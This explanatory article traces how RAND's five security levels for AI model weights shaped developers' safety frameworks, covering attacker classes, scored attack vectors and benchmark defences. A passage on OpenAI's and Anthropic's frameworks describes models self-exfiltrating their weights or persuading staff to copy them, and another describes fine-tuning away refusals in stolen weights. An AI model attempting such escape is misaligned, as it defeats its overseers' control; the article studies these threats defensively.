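# How RAND's security levels for AI model weights entered developers' safety frameworks

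## Model weights, security and developers' safety frameworks

RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, are five grades of protection for AI model weights, each meant to stop a particular class of attacker. RAND, an American research organisation, published the final version in 2024. Several companies that build the most capable AI systems have since adopted part of the scheme in their policies for handling dangerous models, though how much they adopted varies considerably.

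### Model weights and what a thief can do with them

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by values called weights, adds up the products and passes a result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights gradually, using an enormous quantity of data, until the network gives good answers. The weights then stay fixed, and anyone who has them and the architecture (the plan of how many units there are and how they connect) has the model. The weights are stored as a file. Jason Clinton, the head of information security at the AI company Anthropic, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about one such file, roughly a terabyte in size, which held the weights of the company's model Claude.

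The file is worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), or about 750 words. At that price, $78 million would have bought more than fifteen trillion tokens. A thief would still need computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND thinks someone might work out from the structure of the weights.

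Someone who steals a model's weights can also escape the developer's safeguards. A company that sells access to a model normally keeps the weights on its own servers. It trains the model to refuse some requests, such as for help with a nerve agent, and monitors traffic for people trying to get around the refusals. A thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids that monitoring. The refusals are trained into the weights, so a stolen copy still has them, but the thief can remove them by training the model further on examples of forbidden requests with helpful answers. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points to experiments by Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues, who did this cheaply to Llama 2-Chat, a model whose weights Meta had published. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying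 to steal frontier AI models*, that once someone has the weights there is "almost nothing to stop an actor" from abusing the model.

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

Security engineers call the unauthorised copying of weights out of a developer's systems "exfiltration". Developers also have source code, training data and research ideas that rivals would like to see. RAND concentrated on the weights partly because of what a thief could do with them, and partly because they are easier to protect than these other assets.

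One reason is their size. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, and moving that much data over a network takes time and leaves traces. If a developer caps traffic out of the machines that hold the weights at one megabit per second, a single terabyte takes about three months to get out. An architecture is so much smaller that an engineer can memorize it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about traffic caps. Some thought them extremely useful and barely disruptive to legitimate work, while others thought them both ineffective and crippling.

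RAND's other reason is that hardly anyone needs to read the weights, whereas researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run faster need to know the architecture. When a customer asks a question, the servers compute with the weights and return text, while the weights stay on the servers. Most work inside the company can also be done through an interface that lets staff run or test the model without being able to copy it. Training data are even harder to protect than the architecture, because developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from dealers, and so never had sole control of them.

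None of this makes weights easy to guard. A commercial model has to be online to earn money, which rules out locking it in a vault. And some people must have access. An insider threat is theft or sabotage by someone with authorised access, or with that person's help, and the person may act under bribery or extortion as well as from conviction. Nevo offers a piece of arithmetic on this in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Let a chief executive give fifty employees full read access to the weights, and let her be 98 per cent sure of each one. The chance that all fifty hold firm is

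$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36,$$

which leaves nearly two chances in three of a leak. The 98 per cent is a supposition, of course, and the multiplication treats fifty colleagues as fifty unrelated risks. But the sum does explain the interest in read access. Halving the number of readers does as much good as halving the doubt about each of them (either brings the chance of a leak down to about 40 per cent), and it is a good deal easier to arrange.

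### Safety frameworks and the if-then rule

Whether such precautions are worthwhile depends on the model, and in 2023 people disagreed about how much risk openly available weights posed. A policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Percy Liang and other researchers at Stanford and Princeton, quoted by VentureBeat, called the evidence that such weights added much risk "quite limited". William Falcon, who ran the software company Lightning AI, thought it was too late to worry about leaks because capable weights were already free to download. Clinton and Nevo, who were among those most anxious about theft, were concerned about models a few years off. Clinton agreed that the open models of the day did not pose the risks he feared most, and Nevo was not worried about current models either. Nevo did not consider even the best-known leak, of Meta's first Llama model in 2023, a major security event, because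 Meta had been giving the weights to almost anyone who asked. RAND leaves out any model whose weights the developer has chosen to publish, since guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

A safety framework is a published policy in which a developer sets out in advance the safety and security measures that dangerous capabilities would require. The Carnegie Endowment describes the underlying rule as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or further development if necessary. The level of dangerous capability that triggers the requirement is called a capability threshold.

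Suppose a hypothetical company sets its threshold at a model that could coach a person with a college degree and no laboratory experience through making a biological weapon. It promises to keep any such model only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. Nobody can run the real experiment, so every few months its staff test the newest model on easier, harmless versions of the task. The spring model does badly but the autumn model does well, and the company treats the threshold as crossed because it would rather act early than late. Unless the promised security is already in place, the company must then stop work until it is.

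The rule appeals partly because people can accept it while disagreeing about when, or whether, such models will arrive. It offers early protection to those who expect them soon, while committing those who never expect them to little more than some testing. Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks and provisions on weight security in eleven. Cohere and NVIDIA account for the difference, because they promise to protect weights without tying the promise to a threshold.

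A developer that promises stronger security once it crosses a threshold may be unable to provide it at that point, as the commentary site AI Lab Watch points out. RAND expects some of the measures against the strongest attackers to take years to put in place. A developer that has not started by the time test results show it has crossed the threshold must either stop or break its promise, and to the extent that the commitments are voluntary, nobody outside the company can make it stop.

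### What "strong security" leaves open

Even a developer that fully intends to follow its framework has to specify how much security is enough. The invented company promised that theft would be "very unlikely". NVIDIA promises "rigorous security protocols" in the passage that METR quotes. For its most dangerous class of model, Meta promises protection against hacking "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Readers can't tell from these phrases which company's model weights would be harder to steal.

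The phrases are vague because developers have no single quantity to report. Security is made up of many separate practices, and one weak practice can undo the rest. RAND adds that competent organisations, left to themselves, can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what it takes to stop the same attacker. A developer can't settle the matter by publishing its defences in full, because a list of the software it runs and the holes it has yet to close would help an intruder. RAND accepts that security teams know things they cannot responsibly share. Engineers do distrust secrecy as a method. Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told VentureBeat that "security by obscurity" has a bad name, because it works only as long as nobody finds out what you are doing. That is a good reason not to design a defence that depends on secrecy, but it does not oblige developers to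 publish the details of their defences.

RAND notes that general security standards have in recent years moved away from fixed levels and towards letting each organisation define its own needs. That is reasonable when the organisation bears most of the loss from a breach. But if a dangerous model's weights were stolen, much of the loss could fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. RAND argues for a common scale on these grounds. Governments and the public need a rough way to know what a developer's security promise means without inspecting its systems.

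The strength of the promise depends heavily on how the developer words it. A developer may name the attackers it means to stop, as Anthropic does in the version of its policy that METR quotes. The ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) security standard in that version covers attackers including hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and the company's own employees. A requirement of this kind is a security goal. It addresses the danger directly and does not become outdated when techniques change, but it does not specify a method, and outsiders cannot check whether the developer has met it.

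Amazon, by contrast, describes specific measures, such as a particular encryption standard for stored model data and hardware security tokens for the engineers who work with it. An auditor can check each one. But a company can implement every measure on the list and still have a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. RAND stresses that closing one route to the weights does not make up for leaving another open.

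A developer could also commit to a test result, namely that a team hired to steal the weights fails. RAND includes such attempts among its measures for the higher security levels, and both Anthropic and Microsoft provide for outside specialists to attack their systems. However, none of the passages on weight security that METR collected sets a pass mark. One would be useful, because a failed theft is more direct evidence of security than a stated goal or a completed checklist. But that evidence depends on the team's skill and persistence. A team that gives up after a fortnight has shown little about whether the weights would withstand an intelligence service with years to spend. The team also cannot simply copy such a service's methods, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

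Each RAND security level has a number, which stands for a class of attacker, and a list of example measures, some of which are tests. A developer can therefore adopt the number without adopting the measures. Google DeepMind has been open about doing something close to this. Its 2025 framework uses levels that indicate "goals/principles in line with the RAND framework", and the company expects the concrete measures behind each level to change substantially.

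### Four questions to put to a framework

A mention of RAND in a safety framework can mean a great deal or next to nothing. Four questions tell the cases apart:

1. Does the document cite RAND?
2. Does it describe attackers comparable to RAND's?
3. Does it name a RAND level by number?
4. Does it adopt the measures that RAND listed for that level?

Similarity to RAND's levels in one respect is weak evidence of similarity in others, or of RAND's influence. A framework may describe comparable attackers without having taken them from RAND. RAND itself notes that developers' frameworks often defined their levels by attacker before its final report appeared. The same level number can also refer to different degrees of security. Under "Security level 2" at the Emirati company G42, even a state-sponsored group should be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, whereas RAND's SL2 should stop only professional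 hackers who make a moderate effort.

The question about measures is the hardest to answer from published documents because developers don't disclose most of their defences. A company may have installed every measure RAND lists for a level without saying so. A "no" therefore means that the company hasn't publicly committed to those measures, and its actual security could be better or worse than its public commitments suggest.

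## The first frameworks and RAND's interim report, 2023

The first public promises about weights had no security levels, so the same wording could apply to a harmless chatbot and to a model that could help someone build a weapon. In July 2023 leading AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House. Two months later Anthropic (2023) restated the commitment on weights in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company would treat weights as core intellectual property, give access only to people whose jobs required it, set up a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

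The US executive order of October 2023 instead required developers of "dual-use foundation models" (roughly, very capable general-purpose models that might threaten national security) to report on their weights. According to the passage that VentureBeat quotes, they had to give the federal government documents on who owned and possessed the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. This requirement set no security grades or minimum, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately.

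Meanwhile, the British government was collecting companies' practices for its AI Safety Summit that November. Its paper "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety" had a heading on security controls, including securing model weights. Anthropic's answer, *Security controls including securing model weights*, mostly refers readers to a blog post. OpenAI told the summit that it was investing in safeguards against hackers and insiders, and that it shared unreleased weights only with its partner Microsoft. Neither company distinguished levels of security when writing about weights, but their answers are only indirect evidence of what the government's paper asked for.

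### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

Anthropic's policy, published on 19 September 2023, did set security requirements that rise with the AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic modelled this scale loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the pathogens it handles. Weight security is Anthropic's main protection against "containment risk", its term for the danger that comes from merely possessing a powerful model.

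| Level | Models at this level | What security should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | No risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | No requirement |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous capabilities, as in Claude 2 | Protection against "opportunistic attackers" |
| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of an ability to replicate autonomously | Non-state attackers are unlikely to succeed, and states can do so only at "significant expense" |
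| ASL-4 (an early guess) | For example, the primary source of national security risk in a major area | Theft is "prohibitively costly" even for states with help from many employees and from the model itself |

Anthropic counts hacker groups, terrorist groups and industrial spies as non-state attackers, but it leaves out about ten groups that have the resources or backing of a state. This exclusion makes the ASL-3 promise much easier to keep, since those groups are presumably the most capable. The promise about states is even weaker. In the body of the policy, a state must incur "significant expense" to steal the weights, but in the appendix the aim is only "some defense against state-level attackers". Anthropic doesn't specify an amount, and an expense that would hurt a company may be trivial for an intelligence service.

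The appendix also sets out measures, which Anthropic calls security themes. At ASL-2 these include supplier reviews, visitor logs, security training, limits on where staff may store copies of the weights, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. ASL-3 adds stricter measures. Staff should access the weights through managed interfaces rather than download them, and sensitive actions should need more than one person. Work computers should run only approved software, and decoy systems should reveal intruders. A permanent internal team with access to the company's designs and code should test how much damage an insider could do. An auditor could check several of these measures, but others, such as hardening servers against "external attacks", are almost as general as the goal itself.

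Anthropic committed to having the ASL-3 measures ready before it trained an ASL-3 model. It could not wait until release because the standard covers models that are dangerous at any stage of training. If a model passed the threshold during training anyway, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior people, including the chief executive and the head of information security, would decide whether the danger justified deleting them. Anthropic also said its contracts had to bind distribution partners to the same or similar safety measures, including security.

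Anthropic only sketched ASL-4 and expected the details to change a lot. It envisioned security beyond that of the strongest technology companies, with buildings that meet intelligence agencies' physical security standards. Reaching that level would probably take new research and several years of planning.

Anthropic credits RAND three times in the policy. It says it developed the full set of ASL-3 security measures in consultation with the people writing a forthcoming RAND report. According to the appendix, the summaries of the ASL-2 and ASL-3 measures draw on that report, and the report's authors include Sella Nevo of RAND and Dan Lahav of the security company Pattern Labs. Anthropic promised fuller lists of measures once the report was out. The earliest framework therefore already cites RAND, describes attackers and adopts some of RAND's measures, but it names no RAND level by number. Because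 the report had not yet been published, nobody outside the two organisations could check how closely Anthropic had followed it.

### RAND's interim report

RAND published the report in the last months of 2023 as "Securing Artificial Intelligence Model Weights: Interim Report", working paper WR-A2849-1, by Nevo, Lahav, Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny, who was RAND's president. A footnote in RAND's final report, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, gives the authors and year but no day or month. On 19 September, Anthropic still described the interim report as forthcoming. VentureBeat described it as new in an article that mentions the October executive order and seems to date from December.

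One purpose was to work out how someone might steal a model's weights. According to VentureBeat, RAND found 40 "meaningfully distinct" attack vectors, or routes to the weights, ranging from entering a building without permission to using stolen credentials or tampering with a supplier's product. Lahav told VentureBeat that some were classic information security attacks, while others might be unique to AI weights. RAND insisted that the routes were not theoretical, since there was evidence of attackers using them. That evidence doesn't show that anyone had yet used them against an AI developer's weights.

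Nevo thought it "eminently plausible" that within two years models would be significant for national security, for instance because they could help someone develop a biological weapon. He said that, on a conservative extrapolation, developers were not on track to protect their weights from the attackers who would want them a few years later.

It is unclear whether RAND had settled on its five security levels and five classes of attacker by then. VentureBeat mentions neither, and although the final report has both, RAND may have added or changed them after the interim report. RAND labeled the earlier report "interim" and a "working paper", which signaled that the scheme was not finished, and replaced it with the final report in May 2024.

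It is also unclear who advised on the interim version. In the final report, Nevo and colleagues thank many experts, including Jason Clinton of Anthropic and Paul Christiano, a researcher whose work had shaped Anthropic's policy, but some of these experts may have joined only after the interim version was out. Nevo and colleagues also note that not all of them support everything in the report. Anthropic's September policy is better evidence of early contact, because it shows that the company and RAND's authors were exchanging ideas about security measures before either had published a set of levels.

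### OpenAI's beta of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December, rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI rates each model before and after adding safeguards, and uses the first rating to determine the security required. This is the right rating to use, since a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen copy. Anthropic reasoned in the same way. It counted a model as ASL-3 if further work, at less than 1 per cent of the original training cost, could bring out the dangerous capability, and it assumed that such work would remove the model's trained refusals.

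The security requirement was one paragraph under the heading "Asset Protection". OpenAI committed to hardening its security by the time a model reached "high" in any area, in a way "designed to prevent our mitigations and controls from being circumvented via exfiltration". It suggested that this "might" mean restricting access to a short list of named people, running the model only in restricted environments, or giving information security a higher priority, but it did not require any of these measures. OpenAI's own security team both assessed the controls and put them in place. Security was supposed to suit the risk, but OpenAI defined no separate security grade for "critical" models. It recognised that hardening takes time, and planned to forecast risks so that the work could start early.

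OpenAI's requirement does not specify any attackers. Only two worked examples at the end mention them. In one, a model reaches "high" in persuasion, and OpenAI must guard against theft by "relevant actors", who would likely include foreign disinformation groups. In the other, OpenAI forecasts a "critical" rating in cybersecurity and must deal with "all newly relevant actors".

Anthropic sorted thieves mainly by what they were able to do, while OpenAI's examples start from who would want the model. Motive has some relevance, since a model that is good at writing propaganda will attract different thieves from one that is good at hacking, but it is very little help to a security engineer deciding what to build. A foreign disinformation group could be a dozen people in a rented office or a department of an intelligence service, and defences that would stop the small group would barely delay the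 intelligence service. Thieves can also sell what they steal, so the group that wants the model may not be the group that breaks in.

Both companies considered a threat that ordinary security standards leave out, which is that a model might steal its own weights. Anthropic thought even simple measures would probably stop an ASL-3 model from doing so, but at ASL-4 it listed the model among those who might help a state attacker. OpenAI went further and included the danger in its ratings. One way a model can be rated "critical" in autonomy is if it can "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security". The rating therefore depends partly on OpenAI's defences, and better security could lower it even if the model had not changed. OpenAI's sample tests include whether a model can persuade an employee to copy the weights to a new location, and whether it can break through any important layer of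 the defences around them.

OpenAI does not mention RAND, although the interim report was probably public by then. It acknowledges the other organisations that had published responsible scaling policies, so it evidently knew of the approach and chose not to include a ranked list of attackers in its own version.

### Did Anthropic take its attackers from RAND?

Anthropic published its ranking of attackers before RAND published its security levels. RAND's *To Regulate AI, Start with the Supply Chain* (2023), a newsletter item about an article by Matheny, had appeared a month before Anthropic's ranking. It warned that a stolen or leaked model could end up in the wrong hands and called for oversight of hardware, training and deployment, but it did not mention security levels. Anthropic therefore cannot have copied its wording from a published RAND scale, but it was consulting RAND's authors and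 drawing on their unpublished work.

The policy's acknowledgements credit RAND with the security measures, but not with the choice of attackers. Anthropic could have made that choice without RAND's report. It defines "non-state attackers" in a footnote to the passage on dangerous capabilities, where it predicts that AI will first raise the risk of catastrophe from people outside governments. The term applies first to people who would misuse a model, and only then to those who would steal one. A company that expects AI to make terrorists more dangerous before anyone else would naturally want to keep them from stealing a model.

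Anthropic said in *Frontier Model Security* that it was already implementing two-person controls and two existing standards for secure software, SSDF and SLSA. All three are among the ASL-3 measures, and the post must predate the policy because the policy links to it. This weakens the case that RAND was their only source, but it doesn't show that Anthropic arrived at them alone. Its conversations with RAND may have begun before the post, and both standards were available to any security engineer.

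The case for RAND's influence is that its final report ties each list of measures to a class of attacker. If the draft that Anthropic worked from did the same, staff using the measures would almost certainly have noticed the attacker classes. But these policies could equally have influenced RAND, which was consulting people who worked on them. Anthropic says it designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that Christiano was developing with ARC Evals (later renamed METR), and RAND later thanked Christiano too.

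Shared discussion is the most likely explanation, because direct evidence shows that it took place. The published documents don't settle who first proposed sorting security by attacker, though dated drafts or correspondence might. Neither organization probably copied the other's scale wholesale. Anthropic's scale has three broad groups of thieves (opportunists, other non-state attackers and states) and combines a firm promise about one group with a weak promise about another in the same level, whereas RAND's final scale gives each class of attacker its own level.

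## RAND's final report: attackers, security levels and measures, May 2024

RAND set out its final scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*. It announced the report on 30 May 2024 in *One Way to Make AI More Secure*, an issue of its policy newsletter.

The known differences from the interim report are small. Yogev Bar-On and Henry Alexander Bradley were added as authors, and Matheny was moved to the acknowledgements. Nevo and colleagues counted about 38 attack vectors, while VentureBeat had reported about 40 for the interim version. Both figures are approximate, and RAND may have merged a few similar entries. The final report also had two peer reviewers, one from RAND and one from a Washington think tank.

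To build the scheme, RAND sorted attacks into classes by the resources behind them, listed the routes a thief might take to the weights, and estimated how likely each class was to succeed by each route. It then drew up a list of defences to match each class.

### Five classes of attack

RAND groups attackers into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. Each category has a rough limit on the people, time, money and access available for a single attempt.

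| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for the insider, access |
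| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

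The titles are only illustrations, and the definitions take precedence where the two disagree. RAND classifies the operation, so the same attacker can fall into several classes. If an experienced hacker uses one crude attack against thousands of targets, that operation is OC1. A low-priority attempt by a capable hacker group is OC2.

The most capable states appear in both OC4 and OC5. RAND thinks they can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas only a handful of their operations get OC5 resources. (To indicate the scale of state hacking, it cites a Washington Post report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.) A developer's promise to stop "states" is therefore weaker than it seems, because the developer could stop a state's routine operations and still lose its weights to one that gets the state's full resources.

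The budget ceiling grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. A $50 million budget is five times the OC4 ceiling and one-twentieth of the OC5 ceiling. RAND describes the classes as thresholds on a continuum. For operations that fall between classes, it advises picking the class that fits best and adjusting the defences accordingly.

OC3 includes both ten professional hackers with a million dollars and a disgruntled researcher who can't hack but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND put these dissimilar attackers in one class because a robust defence against either requires a comparable investment, although the defences overlap only in part. RAND also defines each class as having all the capacities of the classes below it, so an OC4 operation can use an insider too.

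### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND's list of attack vectors covers only actions that directly help a thief reach the weights or get them out. It leaves out other attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data.

RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully on a real system. It also included several AI-specific vectors because most of the experts who commented thought they were new but likely, and a few advanced ones because several experts testified that states had used them. No public evidence existed for those state attacks, so outsiders have to rely on the experts' testimony.

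For every vector, RAND scored each of the five classes from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds a band of 20 percentage points, so that 3 means 40 to 60 per cent and 5 means more than 80 per cent. Here is one vector from each of the nine categories, with its scores:

| Category | Vectors in it | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
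| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that the owner has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking staff ("social engineering") | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting flaws in its code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
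| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation (training a new model to imitate the target's answers) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Going through services and equipment that the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
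| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

RAND's estimates are for an average technology company with only commonplace defences, equivalent to SL1. If a vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defence. RAND counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker directly closer to the weights, even if several more attacks must follow. The 4 for bribery at OC3 therefore doesn't mean that a crime syndicate has a 60 to 80 per cent chance of stealing a frontier developer's model.

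The scores also take into account how willing the attacker is to accept the costs and risks. This is probably why a military takeover of the premises scores only 2 for OC5, although a major army could presumably manage it. For a class as mixed as OC3, the score reflects whichever member is best at that attack.

RAND scores "candidate placement", which means getting one's own person hired by the target, at 1, 1, 1, 3 and 5 for OC1 to OC5. An amateur (OC1), a lone professional (OC2) or a crime syndicate (OC3) has at most one chance in five of succeeding. A standard state operation (OC4) has roughly even odds, and a top-priority one (OC5) succeeds more than four times in five. The jump at OC4 makes sense because the candidate has to win a job on merit, or appear to, and then work quietly until an opportunity comes. An intelligence service has candidates, cover stories and a year to wait, whereas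 a syndicate has a few months and wants a return on its money.

Each score covers one attempt, and RAND points out that repeated attempts raise the overall chance that somebody gets through. The effect is large even at the bottom of the scale. If five attackers each had a 20 per cent chance and their luck were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67.$$

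In practice the attempts would not be independent, since a company that catches one impostor will look harder for the next. But an attack with a score of 1 can still be a serious danger if enough people try it, and there are far more amateurs than intelligence services.

### How RAND arrived at the scores

RAND interviewed 32 experts (31 in the report's conclusion), 14 of whom worked for frontier AI companies. It asked them for estimates, showed them the tentative scores and invited corrections over several rounds. It then held workshops where the experts could debate in person.

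The published scores are rounded averages only in a loose sense, because some experts gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND therefore describes each score as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion. RAND disregarded opinions that evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a class of attackers whose members had already carried it out.

Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. This was a sensible use of their time, but it makes the scores hard to compare. If no expert disputed a score of 4, a dozen specialists might have agreed with it, or nobody who knew the subject might have looked at it closely. RAND's table doesn't show how many experts gave an opinion on each score.

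The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking, but their views varied widely on physical intrusion, supply chains and human intelligence. They were particularly divided over side-channel attacks, which pick up clues from a machine's physical behaviour, such as its electromagnetic emissions, and over access to a large stock of "zero-days", flaws that a product's maker has not yet discovered or fixed. Most experts agreed that nobody could be confident about the AI-specific vectors. They agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers who worry RAND most.

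RAND thinks it plausible that the scores are too low, because attackers may know routes that security experts have never heard of. Cost estimates can also make an expensive attack on one target seem less likely than it is. A tool for taking over a web browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has it can use it again for far less. RAND also mostly assumed that the attacker is a foreign state trying to steal the weights in secret. A developer whose own government has a record of using state power against domestic targets would find its weights significantly harder to protect.

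### From attackers to security levels

A system at SL1 can likely thwart OC1 operations, and a system at SL2 can likely thwart most OC2 operations. The pattern continues up to SL4, where a system "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states. RAND words SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of those states' top-priority operations.

To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND used the scores. Measures against a vector enter at the lowest level whose matching class scores above 1. If $s_N(v)$ is the score of class $N$ on vector $v$, the level is

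$$L(v) = \min\{N : s_N(v) > 1\}.$$

Candidate placement first scores above 1 at OC4, so defences against it start at SL4. Defences against bribery start at SL3, and those against tricking staff start at SL1, because even amateurs succeed at tricking staff about half the time.

Under the rule, ten of the 38 vectors enter at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one, military takeover, at SL5. RAND's totals for the vectors that only states can use don't quite match the table. The total is "about a dozen" in the summary and eight in the chapter on attack vectors, but nine rows in the table fit the description. The eight may be the vectors that enter at SL4, with military takeover left out.

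By this count, the rule also explains little of SL5. Followed strictly, it would put only defences against an army into SL5. The actual list is long, and nearly all of it strengthens defences against routes that lower levels already cover. These additions make sense because a defence that is adequate against a state's routine work may fail against the same attack done better. OC5 operations score higher than OC4 operations on 24 of the 38 vectors, and they have the maximum score of 5 on 20 vectors. But the rule ignores further increases once a score has passed 1. Most of the SL5 list must therefore come from the other considerations RAND mentions, such as how measures interact, the need for several layers of defence, and further rounds of expert comment. RAND says that it reached the lists by consultation and compromise and that the process was not strictly formulaic.

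### The benchmark measures

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark system, which lists the measures it estimates are the minimum needed to meet that level's goal. The lists cover five settings: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, public access over the internet, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

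| Practice | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Inside the company, with encryption as far as possible | On servers only, with monitoring of copies | Central storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with limits on output built into the hardware | A completely isolated network |
| Testing the defences | Internal reviews | Mandatory outside reviews | Attacks by an elite outside team with access to designs and code | Attempts to steal the weights, and testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies | An active search for undiscovered flaws |
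| Dealing with staff | Basic training for new employees | Regular mandatory training | An insider threat programme | Occasional integrity tests | Supervised access for everyone |
| Independent security layers | No number set | No number set | 2 | 4 | 8 |

**SL1** consists largely of protections a company can buy, and it reliably stops only the most trivial attackers. Modern cloud services include a good deal of protection, to which the company adds multifactor authentication, a log of who has had access to sensitive assets, and reasonably prompt software updates. RAND advises companies at this level against designing their own security products, because such products are more likely to create new vulnerabilities than to fix known ones.

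**SL2** means applying ordinary good practice everywhere. Staff use physical security keys for sensitive work, which makes a stolen password much less useful. The company rewards outsiders who report flaws and keeps track of every copy of the weights. RAND's main worry at this level is a neglected system that lets in an attacker whom the other defences would have stopped. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

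At **SL3** the developer must assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access, whether as an employee, through a zero-day, or by having studied the system longer than its builders did. Authorised users reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions require more than one person's approval. These controls also help against outsiders, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account faces the same restrictions as the employee. The developer also checks its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, and plants decoys to expose intruders.

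RAND wants fewer people to have access to the weights at SL3, but its experts disagreed sharply about how far to cut the number. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless it fell to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND therefore proposes relying more on copy-resistant interfaces, which make the number of people with access less important.

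Under **SL4**, developers can no longer assume that software and general-purpose hardware will work as intended. Where a failure would be critical, the protection has to be in the hardware, which may mean changing how a data centre is set up. Physical limits on output slow down a thief even if he controls the software. SL4 also requires confidential computing, which uses special processor features to protect data while the machine is working on it. This narrows a gap left by encryption in storage, which doesn't protect the weights once the system decrypts them to answer a question. Some other measures would affect the whole company, which would vet its investors and give its security team the authority to refuse compromises that other departments wanted.

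At **SL5**, weights that aren't in use for customers are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. Strict rules on data transfer would prevent even people with approved access from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. Software and hardware come only from the developer or extremely reliable suppliers. If something breaks, security takes priority over restoring service, so an engineer can't plug an outside device into the isolated network to find the fault.

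In the last row of the table, the number of independent layers doubles from level to level. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, and the layers really were independent, two layers would let through one attempt in four, four layers one in sixteen, and eight layers one in 256. The even chance is invented for illustration, and real layers often share a weakness, such as an administrator with the keys to several of them. The doubling looks more like a rule of thumb than the result of a calculation, but it shows how much redundancy RAND thinks a defender needs against attackers who have many zero-days.

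RAND took some of its measures from existing government standards. SL1 to SL4 follow the four stages of the "zero trust" model from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Zero trust is a way of designing networks so that being inside the company's network does not by itself give anyone access. SL3 calls for the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a federal standard for protecting sensitive information, or their equivalent. SL4 calls for compliance with the "High" version of FedRAMP, the American government's security programme for cloud services, and SL5 for protection equivalent to that of top-secret intelligence. Measures like these are useful to an auditor, but another SL4 measure, "significant investment in advanced security systems", is much harder to check.

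### Which levels developers could reach, and when

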